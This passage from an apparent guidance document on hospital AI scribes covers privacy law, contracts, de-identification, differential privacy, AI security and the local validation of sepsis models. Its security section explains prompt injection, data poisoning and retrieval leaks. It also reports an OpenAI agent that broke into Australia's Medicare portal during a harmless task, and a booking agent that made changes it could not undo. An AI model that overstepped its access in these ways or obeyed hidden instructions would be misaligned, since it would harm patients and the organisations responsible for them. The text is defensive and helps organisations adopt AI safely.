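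HIPAA has no direct equivalent to the GDPR's assessment of whether data processing is necessary. Its required risk analysis covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data, but not whether the hospital should record a conversation at all. An American hospital could add a necessity assessment with very little extra work.

The hospital can use one description of the product for both the DPIA and the AI impact assessment, but it should answer each assessment's questions separately.

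### What to put in the contract

The contract is the hospital's main means of controlling data on someone else's computers. NHS England provides a template agreement, and HIPAA sets minimum terms for American hospitals, but the hospital should check at least the following:

| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Retention | Deletion of audio, transcripts, logs and backups by fixed deadlines, with a way to pause it |
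| Training | No use of the hospital's data to train, test or improve any model without separate written permission |
| Location | A list of the countries where the supplier stores and processes data, and from which its support staff can see them |
| Subcontractors | Their names and tasks, notice before any change, a right to object and the same restrictions on each of them |
| Breaches | Notice to the hospital within 24 hours |
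| Inspection | Evidence that the supplier follows these terms, and a right to audit it |
| Ending the contract | Return or destruction of all data, with written confirmation |

Contract terms on AI training are the easiest to get wrong. A contract may forbid training on "patient data" but let the supplier de-identify the data first. De-identified data fall outside HIPAA's privacy restrictions, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Feeding the Machine* (2026), so a short clause allowing de-identification can amount to permission to train. Suppliers that call their work research still need the hospital's agreement. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) notes that business associate agreements typically do not permit research use and that the parties often have to negotiate it.

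The hospital should settle this before signing the contract, because removing one patient's data from a trained model is very hard. The US health department's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* requires the supplier to return or destroy patient data when the contract ends, "if feasible". A supplier could argue that destroying what a model has learned is not feasible.

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. A transfer needs a legal basis, such as a formal decision that the other country protects data adequately, or standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. These rules can still apply to data stored on a server in Frankfurt if support staff can open the files from outside the EU. American authorities can also order a US company to hand over data it controls in Europe.

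HIPAA also does not give a hospital the right to audit its supplier, although the supplier must make its records on patient data available to the US health secretary, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2018). The Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on technology risk in finance, requires banks to include audit rights in their contracts for technology that supports critical functions. A hospital has to negotiate for the same right, and a small one may have to settle for an independent auditor's report.

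### Four ways to run a model

Privacy also depends on who operates the computers that run the model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, so an organisation can use it without sending data to the developer.

| Option | Privacy | Cost | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, such as a free chatbot | Weak: the company sets the terms and may train on what users enter | Free or a small monthly fee | Often very good, but no connection to patient records |
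| Enterprise contract | Good if the contract is good, though the supplier still handles the data | A fee per user or per use | Access to the strongest commercial models |
| Private cloud, meaning rented computers reserved for the organisation | Better control of access and location, though a cloud company runs the machines | High: reserved computers cost money when idle, and someone must manage them | Open-weight models and some commercial ones |
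| Own hardware with an open-weight model | Potentially the best, because data can stay in the building | High at the start, plus staff, power and spare machines | Usually behind the strongest commercial models, but adequate for many drafting tasks |

Morgan Lewis advises against entering patient data into public AI tools. Patients could in theory authorise it, but the legal and reputational risks would be considerable.

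Running an AI model on its own hardware is difficult for a hospital. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 60 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, and a busy hospital needs enough capacity to serve dozens of clinics at once. The hospital must also install security updates and keep the system running on nights and weekends. If it does this badly, its patients' data may be less safe than with a competent supplier.

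A hospital with no AI specialists should normally choose an enterprise contract. It should ask where the scribe runs and whether the supplier passes transcripts to another company's model, since what looks like one service may involve several. A large bank with its own engineers may prefer a private cloud, and an agency that holds state secrets may have to use its own hardware even if the model is weaker.

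### Removing identities

De-identification means removing or changing details so that data no longer identify a person. HIPAA allows two methods. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, voice prints and most parts of dates, and must not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Under expert determination, a qualified person documents why the risk of identification is very small.

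The GDPR is stricter about when the resulting data count as anonymous. If the hospital replaces names with codes but keeps the key, the data are pseudonymised, and they are still personal data for the hospital. Data are anonymous only if nobody could identify a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

Consultations are hard to de-identify because the details people mention can identify someone even without a name. A transcript might, for example, describe the headteacher of a village school who broke her hip at the summer fair. Software can find phone numbers reliably, but it is less reliable at detecting that a story fits only one person. With audio, relatives and colleagues can also recognise the voice.

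Removing obvious identifiers from a table may not be enough to prevent re-identification. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, built a statistical model to estimate how often a match in an incomplete dataset would be the right person. They estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. An attacker would first need those details from another source, so the estimate does not mean that someone could name nearly everyone in a medical dataset.

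Language models make the search for other sources easier. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used them to match pseudonymous online accounts to other profiles. In their best result, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of their proposed matches were correct. The best older method found almost none. Medical notes differ from online posts and are harder to obtain, but they contain the same sort of personal detail. A hospital should therefore treat de-identified transcripts as confidential and forbid recipients from trying to identify anyone.

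### What a trained model can reveal

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early language model, and checked 1,800 passages they suspected were memorised. About 600 matched the training data word for word, and some of these contained names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

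Most of that text came from the public internet, so these results do not measure how often a scribe would repeat patients' words. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests for models trained on health records. The tests distinguish harmful leaks from harmless ones and account for how much the attacker already knows. A model that guesses a patient's age correctly may only have learned a general pattern. A much worse leak would be one that lets someone who knows a few of a patient's test results use the model to learn about the patient's HIV diagnosis.

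Using a model doesn't by itself train it. If the supplier runs a fixed model and discards each transcript, the model cannot memorise the consultation, although the supplier's logs can still leak. The hospital should therefore ask about training and storage separately.

### Learning without pooling the records

Hospitals sometimes want to build a model together, for instance to predict sepsis in patients whom no single hospital sees often. Federated learning lets them do this while each keeps its own records:

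1. The hospitals agree on the model, what it should predict and how each will format its data.
2. A coordinator sends every hospital a copy of the current model.
3. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients.
4. Each sends back the changes to the model's numbers, called weights, and keeps the records.
5. The coordinator averages the weights, giving more influence to hospitals with more records.
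6. The coordinator sends out the combined model, and the hospitals repeat the process until it stops improving.

Suppose training moves one weight to 0.2 at a hospital with 3,000 records and to 0.6 at a hospital with 1,000. The weighted average is (3,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.6) ÷ 4,000, or 0.3.

In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) trained a model across 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients would need. On average, it scored 16% higher on a standard measure of accuracy than models trained by single institutions.

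Federated learning can still expose training data. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the data from the weight updates that hospitals share, and the finished model can memorise records as any other model can. Hospitals can encrypt the updates so that the coordinator sees only their sum, which prevents the reconstruction but does not stop the model from memorising records. They also need compatible records and staff who can run the training, so a hospital without an AI team would probably join an existing network or not take part.

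A secure research environment keeps data in a controlled system, where approved researchers work with them and staff check results before releasing them. In OpenSAFELY, an English system for analysing GP records, researchers write their programs using dummy data. The system then runs the programs on the real records and releases only checked summaries. *Factors associated with COVID-19-related death using OpenSAFELY* (Williamson, Walker and colleagues, 2020) used it to study more than 17 million adults. This approach suits research and model testing much better than a scribe, which has to work in the clinic while the patient is talking. Its weak points are that checking takes time and that summaries describing very few people could identify them.

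### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to a published result, which puts a mathematically guaranteed limit on what the result can reveal about any one person.

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only because one includes a particular person's record. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

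The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. This means that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e to the power epsilon (ε). A smaller epsilon gives more privacy. When epsilon is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so someone who sees the result learns little about whether a given patient was in the data.

Suppose the hospital wants to publish how many patients refused the scribe. One person can change this count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. A common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by epsilon, here 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The standard deviation of the noise is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 2.8.

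If 400 patients refused, noise of this size hardly matters, because the published figure will be within 6 of the true count about 95% of the time, an error of at most 1.5%. If four patients in a small clinic refused, the published figure could easily be 1 or 8, and there is about a 7% chance that it will be zero or below. The hospital can't fix this with better software that gives the same guarantee, because one person's presence shows most in small counts. It could combine counts from several clinics or publish less often.

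Each additional question also weakens the privacy guarantee. If the hospital answers ten questions about the same patients, each with an epsilon of 0.5, the total can reach 5, and the factor rises from 1.65 to about 148. An analyst who could repeat the same question many times could average out the noise, so the hospital needs to set a limit on total epsilon and stop answering when it reaches that limit.

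Developers can use a related method to train models, limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding noise to the changes. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in 2025. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but said such models perform comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to individual short sequences of text, whereas a patient's record may contain hundreds of them. A hospital offered a "differentially private" product should ask for the value of epsilon and whether the guarantee protects a passage, a consultation or a whole patient.

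### Use outside research

Hospitals have adopted these techniques unevenly. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 studies and found that only 5.2% involved real-life applications. Most of the rest were proofs of concept. Google has used federated learning in its phone keyboard for years, but it controls the keyboard software on every phone, whereas hospitals use different record systems and have separate lawyers.

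The best-known use of differential privacy is the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw electoral districts, under a slightly looser definition than the one above. This is a very weak formal guarantee, which the bureau accepted because it needed accurate figures for small areas. It is therefore hard to judge how much privacy the technique provides without knowing epsilon.

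Secure research environments are most developed in health care. The EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, makes them the standard way to give researchers and companies access to health records for approved purposes, including training and testing algorithms. Most of these provisions are due to apply from March 2029. For a hospital that only wants to buy an AI scribe, a good contract and prompt deletion will protect patient data better than any of these techniques.

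### Do privacy rules block useful AI?

Privacy rules can keep data from people who would use it well. A model trained on patients from only one hospital may fail on patients elsewhere, and no single hospital has enough records of rare diseases. Patients will never know that a better model would have found their cancer, so they can't sue over it as they could over a leak. In a guide for policymakers, the Digital Regulation Platform lists limited access to specialist data among the barriers that have held back generative AI in Europe, along with fragmented markets and regulatory uncertainty.

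EU governments have accepted part of this argument in their position on changes to the GDPR, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that organisations could develop and run AI without consent on the basis of a "legitimate interest", if this interest outweighs those of the people concerned. Pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for an outside recipient who cannot identify anyone. Organisations would have 96 hours to report a breach to the regulator, up from 72, and would only have to report breaches likely to pose a high risk.

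The governments' position is not law. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and then the institutions have to negotiate. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, calls the change "digital expropriation", a phrase that suggests broader permission to use health data than the text gives. Under the new exception for AI, health data could appear in training material only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output. A scribe company could not rely on this exception to collect consultations for training. If it processes data on the hospital's behalf, it would also remain under the GDPR even when the data are pseudonymised. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the governments also rejected a Commission proposal to narrow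 the definition of personal data.

Defenders of privacy rules reply that people share data because the rules protect them. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that businesses and citizens take part in a market only as far as they can rely on its protections. England's experience supports this. When the government planned to collect GP records centrally in 2021, more than a million people opted out in a single month, and the government postponed the plan. OpenSAFELY had already analysed millions of GP records without moving them to a new central database.

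Rules can also require organisations to share data. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the US health department issued a new HIPAA rule in November 2026 that gives patients their records within 15 days and makes transfers to personal health apps free. The official in charge is "convinced" that the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination, Hughes (2026) reports in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*.

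The reply is stronger for hospitals than for companies that train large models. Such a company may need data that the law bars it from using. A hospital is more likely to have data it could use lawfully but too few staff to work out how. Template assessments, standard contracts and named security standards would help with that, but weaker rules on training would not.

The hospital can already get the real consultations it needs to test its scribe. It could ask 50 patients for explicit consent, including some who speak English as a second language. Its contract with the supplier would bar the supplier from training on the recordings. Once staff had scored the notes, the supplier would delete the audio and confirm the deletion in writing.

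## Securing AI systems and their suppliers

Contract terms bind the supplier but do not stop attackers. Much of securing an AI system is ordinary cybersecurity, such as installing updates, controlling who can log in and keeping backups. AI also adds its own problems, because a language model can mistake text it reads for an instruction, and an agent can act on that mistake before anyone notices.

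These problems matter more as a system gains the power to act. Suppose the hospital's scribe has only saved drafts so far, and the doctors now want it to file notes in the patient record and prepare referrals. If it could do this, an attacker who took control of it could change what other doctors read.

### What AI adds to ordinary security

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for ranking the security flaws of websites, keeps a similar list for software built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August, drawing on hundreds of experts and thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency, which means that a system can do more than its task requires,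 ranked sixth in 2025, according to ReversingLabs. The ranking is a guide to which threats deserve attention, but it does not measure how well any defence works.

In prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in what it reads. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An AI scribe that reads letters from outside the hospital before it drafts a note has the same weakness, since anyone who can send the hospital a letter can add text to the model's input.

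Suppliers can filter out suspicious text and label outside documents as untrusted. Both measures help, but a filter that catches one wording can miss another, and a model may still follow instructions in a labelled document. The hospital should assume that some hidden instructions will get through and limit what the model can do after reading them. If the model can only draft text for a doctor to check, an attacker might still get a false sentence into a note but could not make the model email the record to a stranger.

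An attacker who can alter training data can teach a model a fault, which is called data poisoning. The hospital can help protect the sepsis alert it built itself by restricting who may change the training records, keeping dated copies and testing each new version on records not used for training. Insurance Business' *ASD flags AI supply chain risks for Australian businesses* reports similar advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency. Testing cannot rule out poisoning, because a poisoned model may behave normally until its input contains a phrase or pattern that the testers never tried. The hospital usually cannot inspect the training data of a scribe it bought, so it has to rely on the supplier's precautions.

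Many AI assistants search an organisation's documents for passages relevant to a question and pass them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This can expose confidential files without any attack. To make searching fast, the software usually indexes the documents in advance, sometimes using an account that can read all of them. If the software does not then check what the person asking is allowed to see, a receptionist who asks about staffing could receive part of a colleague's sick-leave file.

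The software should therefore check the user's permissions for every document at the time of the search, and the hospital should keep its most sensitive files out of the index. These checks don't protect files whose permissions are too broad. A folder that someone opened to the whole hospital ten years ago may have done no harm while nobody knew it was there, but an assistant can find it in seconds.

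Attackers can also reach a hospital through its suppliers. An AI scribe may depend on hundreds of free software components as well as the companies that run its models, and an attacker who compromises any of these may get in through a connection the hospital trusts. ASD recommends vetting suppliers, writing security requirements into purchases and keeping a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, the hospital can use the list to see which of its products contain that component. The list doesn't help against undiscovered flaws or a malicious update from a trusted supplier. The hospital can limit the damage from these by giving the supplier's connection few permissions and making sure it can cut the connection without the supplier's help.

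An agent with too many permissions can cause harm even if no one attacks it. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. An agent that books hospital appointments could similarly remove a patient from the waiting list for a scan.

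The usual defence is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. OWASP adds "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, limited tasks. Neither principle removes the risk, because an agent can still misuse the access it needs, such as a class-booking assistant's permission to change bookings. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, so its users will keep asking the IT department to loosen them.

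### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*). Binance published its own account of the attack, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how it unfolded.

In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search advert and installed a fake version of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and his colleagues did. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and had him download an "assignment" onto his work computer. The file contained malicious code that his security software did not detect.

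On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and through it compromised the computers of the wallet engineer and a third colleague. They found a token, a kind of digital key, on the wallet engineer's computer that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used the token to launch the theft, and the wallets sent out the cryptocurrency in about four minutes.

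An internal AI tool with access to many staff computers can therefore give an attacker a route from one computer to the next. A hospital should ask whether any assistant it installs could create such a route. The stolen token is an older problem, since a powerful token on a laptop is dangerous whether or not the organisation uses AI.

The theft is weaker evidence about how AI tools fail. Muncaster does not report how the attackers misused the tool, so they may have tricked a model or just used access the tool already had. They also may not have needed the tool, because they had infected two engineers' computers by other means. The account comes from the victim, which has an interest in making the attack look sophisticated. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

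### The breach of the Medicare portal

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research team asked an AI agent to study public spending on medicine. The agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then turned to the Medicare portal. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of the program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

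After a review of past agent runs, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, almost eight weeks later. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

The breach is good evidence that an agent with a harmless task can break into a computer system, and that its operator may not notice for weeks. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that organisations should assume they cannot see such behaviour either unless they monitor their agents as they run. But the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so one breach is little guide to how often a commercial product would do the same. There is also no evidence that anyone's medical history leaked.

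Another organisation's AI agent found a flaw in a service that Services Australia had on the public internet. A hospital that refuses to adopt AI therefore still has to protect its website, booking system and patient portal against other people's agents.

A hospital, bank or government body also cannot assume that an AI company will warn it promptly about an incident. Australia's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks in November, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Officials will consider deadlines for reporting incidents, but the review did not create a duty to report them.

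### What current guidance asks for

The most directly useful guidance on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released jointly on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies want organisations to introduce agents gradually, start with low-risk tasks, strictly control privileges and identities, monitor agents continuously and maintain human oversight. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that organisations should ideally use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that edits patient records by itself would therefore be unsuitable as a hospital's first use of the technology.

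NIST has two relevant projects, both unfinished. One, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The comment period ended in January 2026, and NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still lists the draft as under review.

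The second project will adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned sets of guidelines, covering generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and developers. So far NIST has outlined only the set for predictive AI, so hospitals will have to wait for its detailed controls on agents. NIST has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in the names of both projects, so it helps to search for both terms.

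OWASP's lists are more technical and better suited to the people who configure a system. OWASP (2025) also has a list for agents, which begins with hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and compromised supply chains. Its example of a hijacked goal is EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden prompts extract data through an AI assistant. The 2026 list for language models includes mappings to NIST's work and other frameworks, which could save the hospital some effort on its crosswalk.

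Most of these demands extend controls that a hospital should already have:

| Demand | In ordinary security standards? | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes | Limits on what an agent may decide, as well as what it may open |
| Identity management | Yes | A separate identity for each agent, so that logs do not attribute its actions to a doctor |
| Supplier checks | Yes | Questions about models and training data |
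| Logs and monitoring | Yes | A record of what the model read and which actions it took |
| Human approval | Partly, as when a bank requires a second signature | Approval of actions that an agent proposes |
| Protection from poisoned data | Partly, through controls on who may change data | Tests for faults that a model has learned |
| Protection from hidden instructions | Only loosely, in rules on checking what users type into forms | Treating everything the model reads as possibly hostile |

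A hospital that already follows an information security standard can add the AI requirements to its existing controls. It will probably need outside help with the last two rows, where its security staff have the least experience.

### Letting the scribe write to the record

The hospital can avoid some of the risk by not making the scribe an agent. The language model can write the text, while ordinary software with fixed steps puts it in the right place after the doctor approves it. A hidden instruction might then change a note's wording, but it could not make the software open another patient's file. The hospital should ask the supplier whether the product works this way.

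The IT department should start by listing every system the scribe can read or change, the account it uses for each, and every point where text from outside the hospital enters. It should then log in with the scribe's own accounts to check the list, because the supplier's description may be out of date. An account created in a hurry for the pilot may well have access to every patient's records.

With the map in hand, the hospital can decide on the least access that would still let the scribe do its job:

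| Action | Permission | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the name, medicines and allergies of the patient in the room | Yes, during the appointment | None |
| Read the rest of the record | No | Not applicable |
| Save a draft | Yes, in a separate drafts area | None |
| File a note | Yes | The doctor signs the final text |
| Change the medicines or allergies list | No | The doctor makes the change by hand |
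| Send a referral | It may only prepare one | The doctor checks the recipient and text, then sends it |
| Delete or overwrite an earlier note | No | Not applicable |

The patient record system may offer only a general permission to write to the record. If so, the hospital can limit the scribe to producing drafts until the record supplier provides a narrower permission.

The next job is to separate sensitive data. The scribe's account should have no access to psychiatric notes, child protection files or the health records of the hospital's own staff. Each consultation should start afresh, so that text from one patient cannot appear in the next patient's note. The supplier's engineers should test changes on a copy of the system filled with invented patient records.

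Human approval protects patients only if the doctor reads what is on the screen. A doctor who has to approve every small step will soon click without looking, so the hospital should require approval only for actions with real consequences. The screen should show exactly what the AI scribe will file or send, with drugs, doses and allergies highlighted. A bank whose agent prepares payments can also limit the amount, a safeguard that still works when the person approving the payments is tired. The hospital could block the scribe's connection if it tries to file far more notes than the clinic has patients.

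For each consultation, the hospital should log who started the scribe, which version ran, what it read and wrote, who approved the result and when, so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened. The hospital should store the log where neither the scribe nor its supplier can alter it, and restrict access because it contains patient data. A log reviewed only after an intrusion cannot stop it. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised live monitoring, alerts and a means of halting agents.

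### Rehearsing an incident

The Medicare documents show how a warning can be delayed inside an organisation. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but its staff found the email only in a "daily sweep" of the inbox almost 36 hours later. They began to check the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

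Nobody can know whether a rehearsal would have shortened these delays, but it could have shown with little effort that an urgent message to that address might wait more than a day.

The hospital could gather the lead outpatient doctor, the clinical safety officer, the data protection officer and someone from IT for two hours. The exercise might begin with an email from the scribe's supplier, sent to the hospital's general address on a Friday evening, which warns that an intruder may have altered notes for the past week. The group would then work through some practical questions:

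- Who reads that inbox at the weekend, and whom do they ring?
- Who can disable the scribe's account at night, and do they have the authority to do it?
- How will doctors write their notes on Saturday morning?
- How can the hospital find every note that the scribe filed that week, and who will check them for false allergies and wrong doses?
- Who informs patients, regulators and any clinic that received a referral?

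Answering the second question requires a test as well as discussion. The IT department should disable the account during a quiet clinic, time how long it takes and confirm that the scribe can no longer reach the record. The test may reveal that the supplier has a second connection missing from the map. The hospital should repeat the test after any major change to the product.

### Whether to wait

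Organisations have a reasonable security case for delaying the use of AI agents. NIST has not finished its controls for agents, the cyber agencies advise against giving agents sensitive work, and filters cannot reliably stop prompt injection. A hospital that waits a year can learn from other organisations' accidents. A small hospital has more reason to wait if the only person who understands its network also handles routine IT support.

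The opposing worry is that attackers will use AI while defenders delay. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes attackers using AI to work faster, at larger scale and with more sophistication, and suggests that defenders use it to analyse and prioritise threats. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the Australian government expects advanced AI to shorten attacks from days to hours.

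This is a good argument for improving security quickly, but not for letting a scribe write to the patient record, since a scribe does not defend anything. The Australian government told its own agencies to fix long-neglected basics and said they did not need the most advanced models to stay secure. ASD's immediate advice in *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* is to make a named executive accountable for the risk and accept that internet-facing services will sometimes go down briefly for urgent repairs. A hospital can accept such outages much more easily for its public website than for its prescribing system, so it needs a practised way of working on paper.

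Doctors may keep using unapproved AI scribes while the hospital waits, so it could approve one that only saves drafts. The hospital could then withhold permission to file notes until IT has mapped the scribe's access and cut off that access in a test. It should wait longer before approving any agent that sends referrals by itself. *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports the same principle from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), that organisations should increase an agent's autonomy only as they gain assurance that it is safe.

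A large bank has stronger reasons than most hospitals to use AI in its defences now, because thieves have more to gain from attacking it and its security staff can check what the AI finds. At most hospitals, a security engineer would do more good in the next hour by installing overdue updates.

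## Testing a system before use and monitoring it afterwards

An AI scribe can record the wrong dose even when its access is tightly restricted. To learn how often that happens, the hospital needs to test the scribe on the hospital's own data and in its own working conditions, which is called local validation. The hospital's control on testing already requires pass marks, realistic conditions and a written decision, but the hospital still has to design a test that a bad product would fail.

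### Why a supplier's figures may not hold

Suppose a supplier offers a sepsis alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert goes off. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it stays silent. A nurse needs a third figure, the chance that a patient has sepsis when the alert goes off. Statisticians call this the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, meaning how common sepsis is among the patients:

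Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The effect is easiest to see with 1,000 patients:

| | If 10% have sepsis | If 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of these patients) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of these patients) | 90 | 98 |
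| Share of alerts that are right | 80 ÷ 170 = 47% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

The same alert is right almost half the time in one hospital and one time in seven in another, even if the supplier's accuracy claims are true. The rarer the event, the larger the share of alerts that are false. If 1% of benefit claims were fraudulent and a government agency used an equally accurate tool to find them, more than nine in ten of the people flagged would be innocent.

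Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between hospitals. The review *Transforming sepsis management* attributes inconsistent results to differences in patients, medical practice and data quality.

A supplier's accuracy figures also depend on how it counts alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a commercial sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model produced a new score for each patient every 15 minutes. When they judged each stay by its highest score, 14.5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, or about six false alerts for each true one. They then judged the scores hour by hour, counting an alert as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours. By that measure, about 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

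Both figures describe the same model and the same patients. The hourly count is strict, because it classes a warning given 12 hours early as false, but it is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. A supplier that quotes only the first figure is telling the truth, but the hospital could badly underestimate how often warnings will interrupt staff.

### A sepsis alert that failed outside testing

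Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. A perfect model would always do so, and one that guesses at random would do so half the time. Epic's model did so 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% the company had reported.

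*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that Epic's sepsis alert went off for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Epic had claimed higher accuracy because of how it defined sepsis, not because it miscalculated. It identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well on such a test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, which doesn't help the doctors. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

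In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The model ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and did better than the first version at every site.

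The results still varied widely between sites. The researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The threshold was 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. The model also cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The accuracy figures leave out sepsis cases from that period, which made up 30% of the total at Michigan.

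The 2021 result is therefore out of date for Epic's current model, but it was still relevant to many patients in August 2025, when more than 100 organisations were using the first version.

### What to ask the supplier

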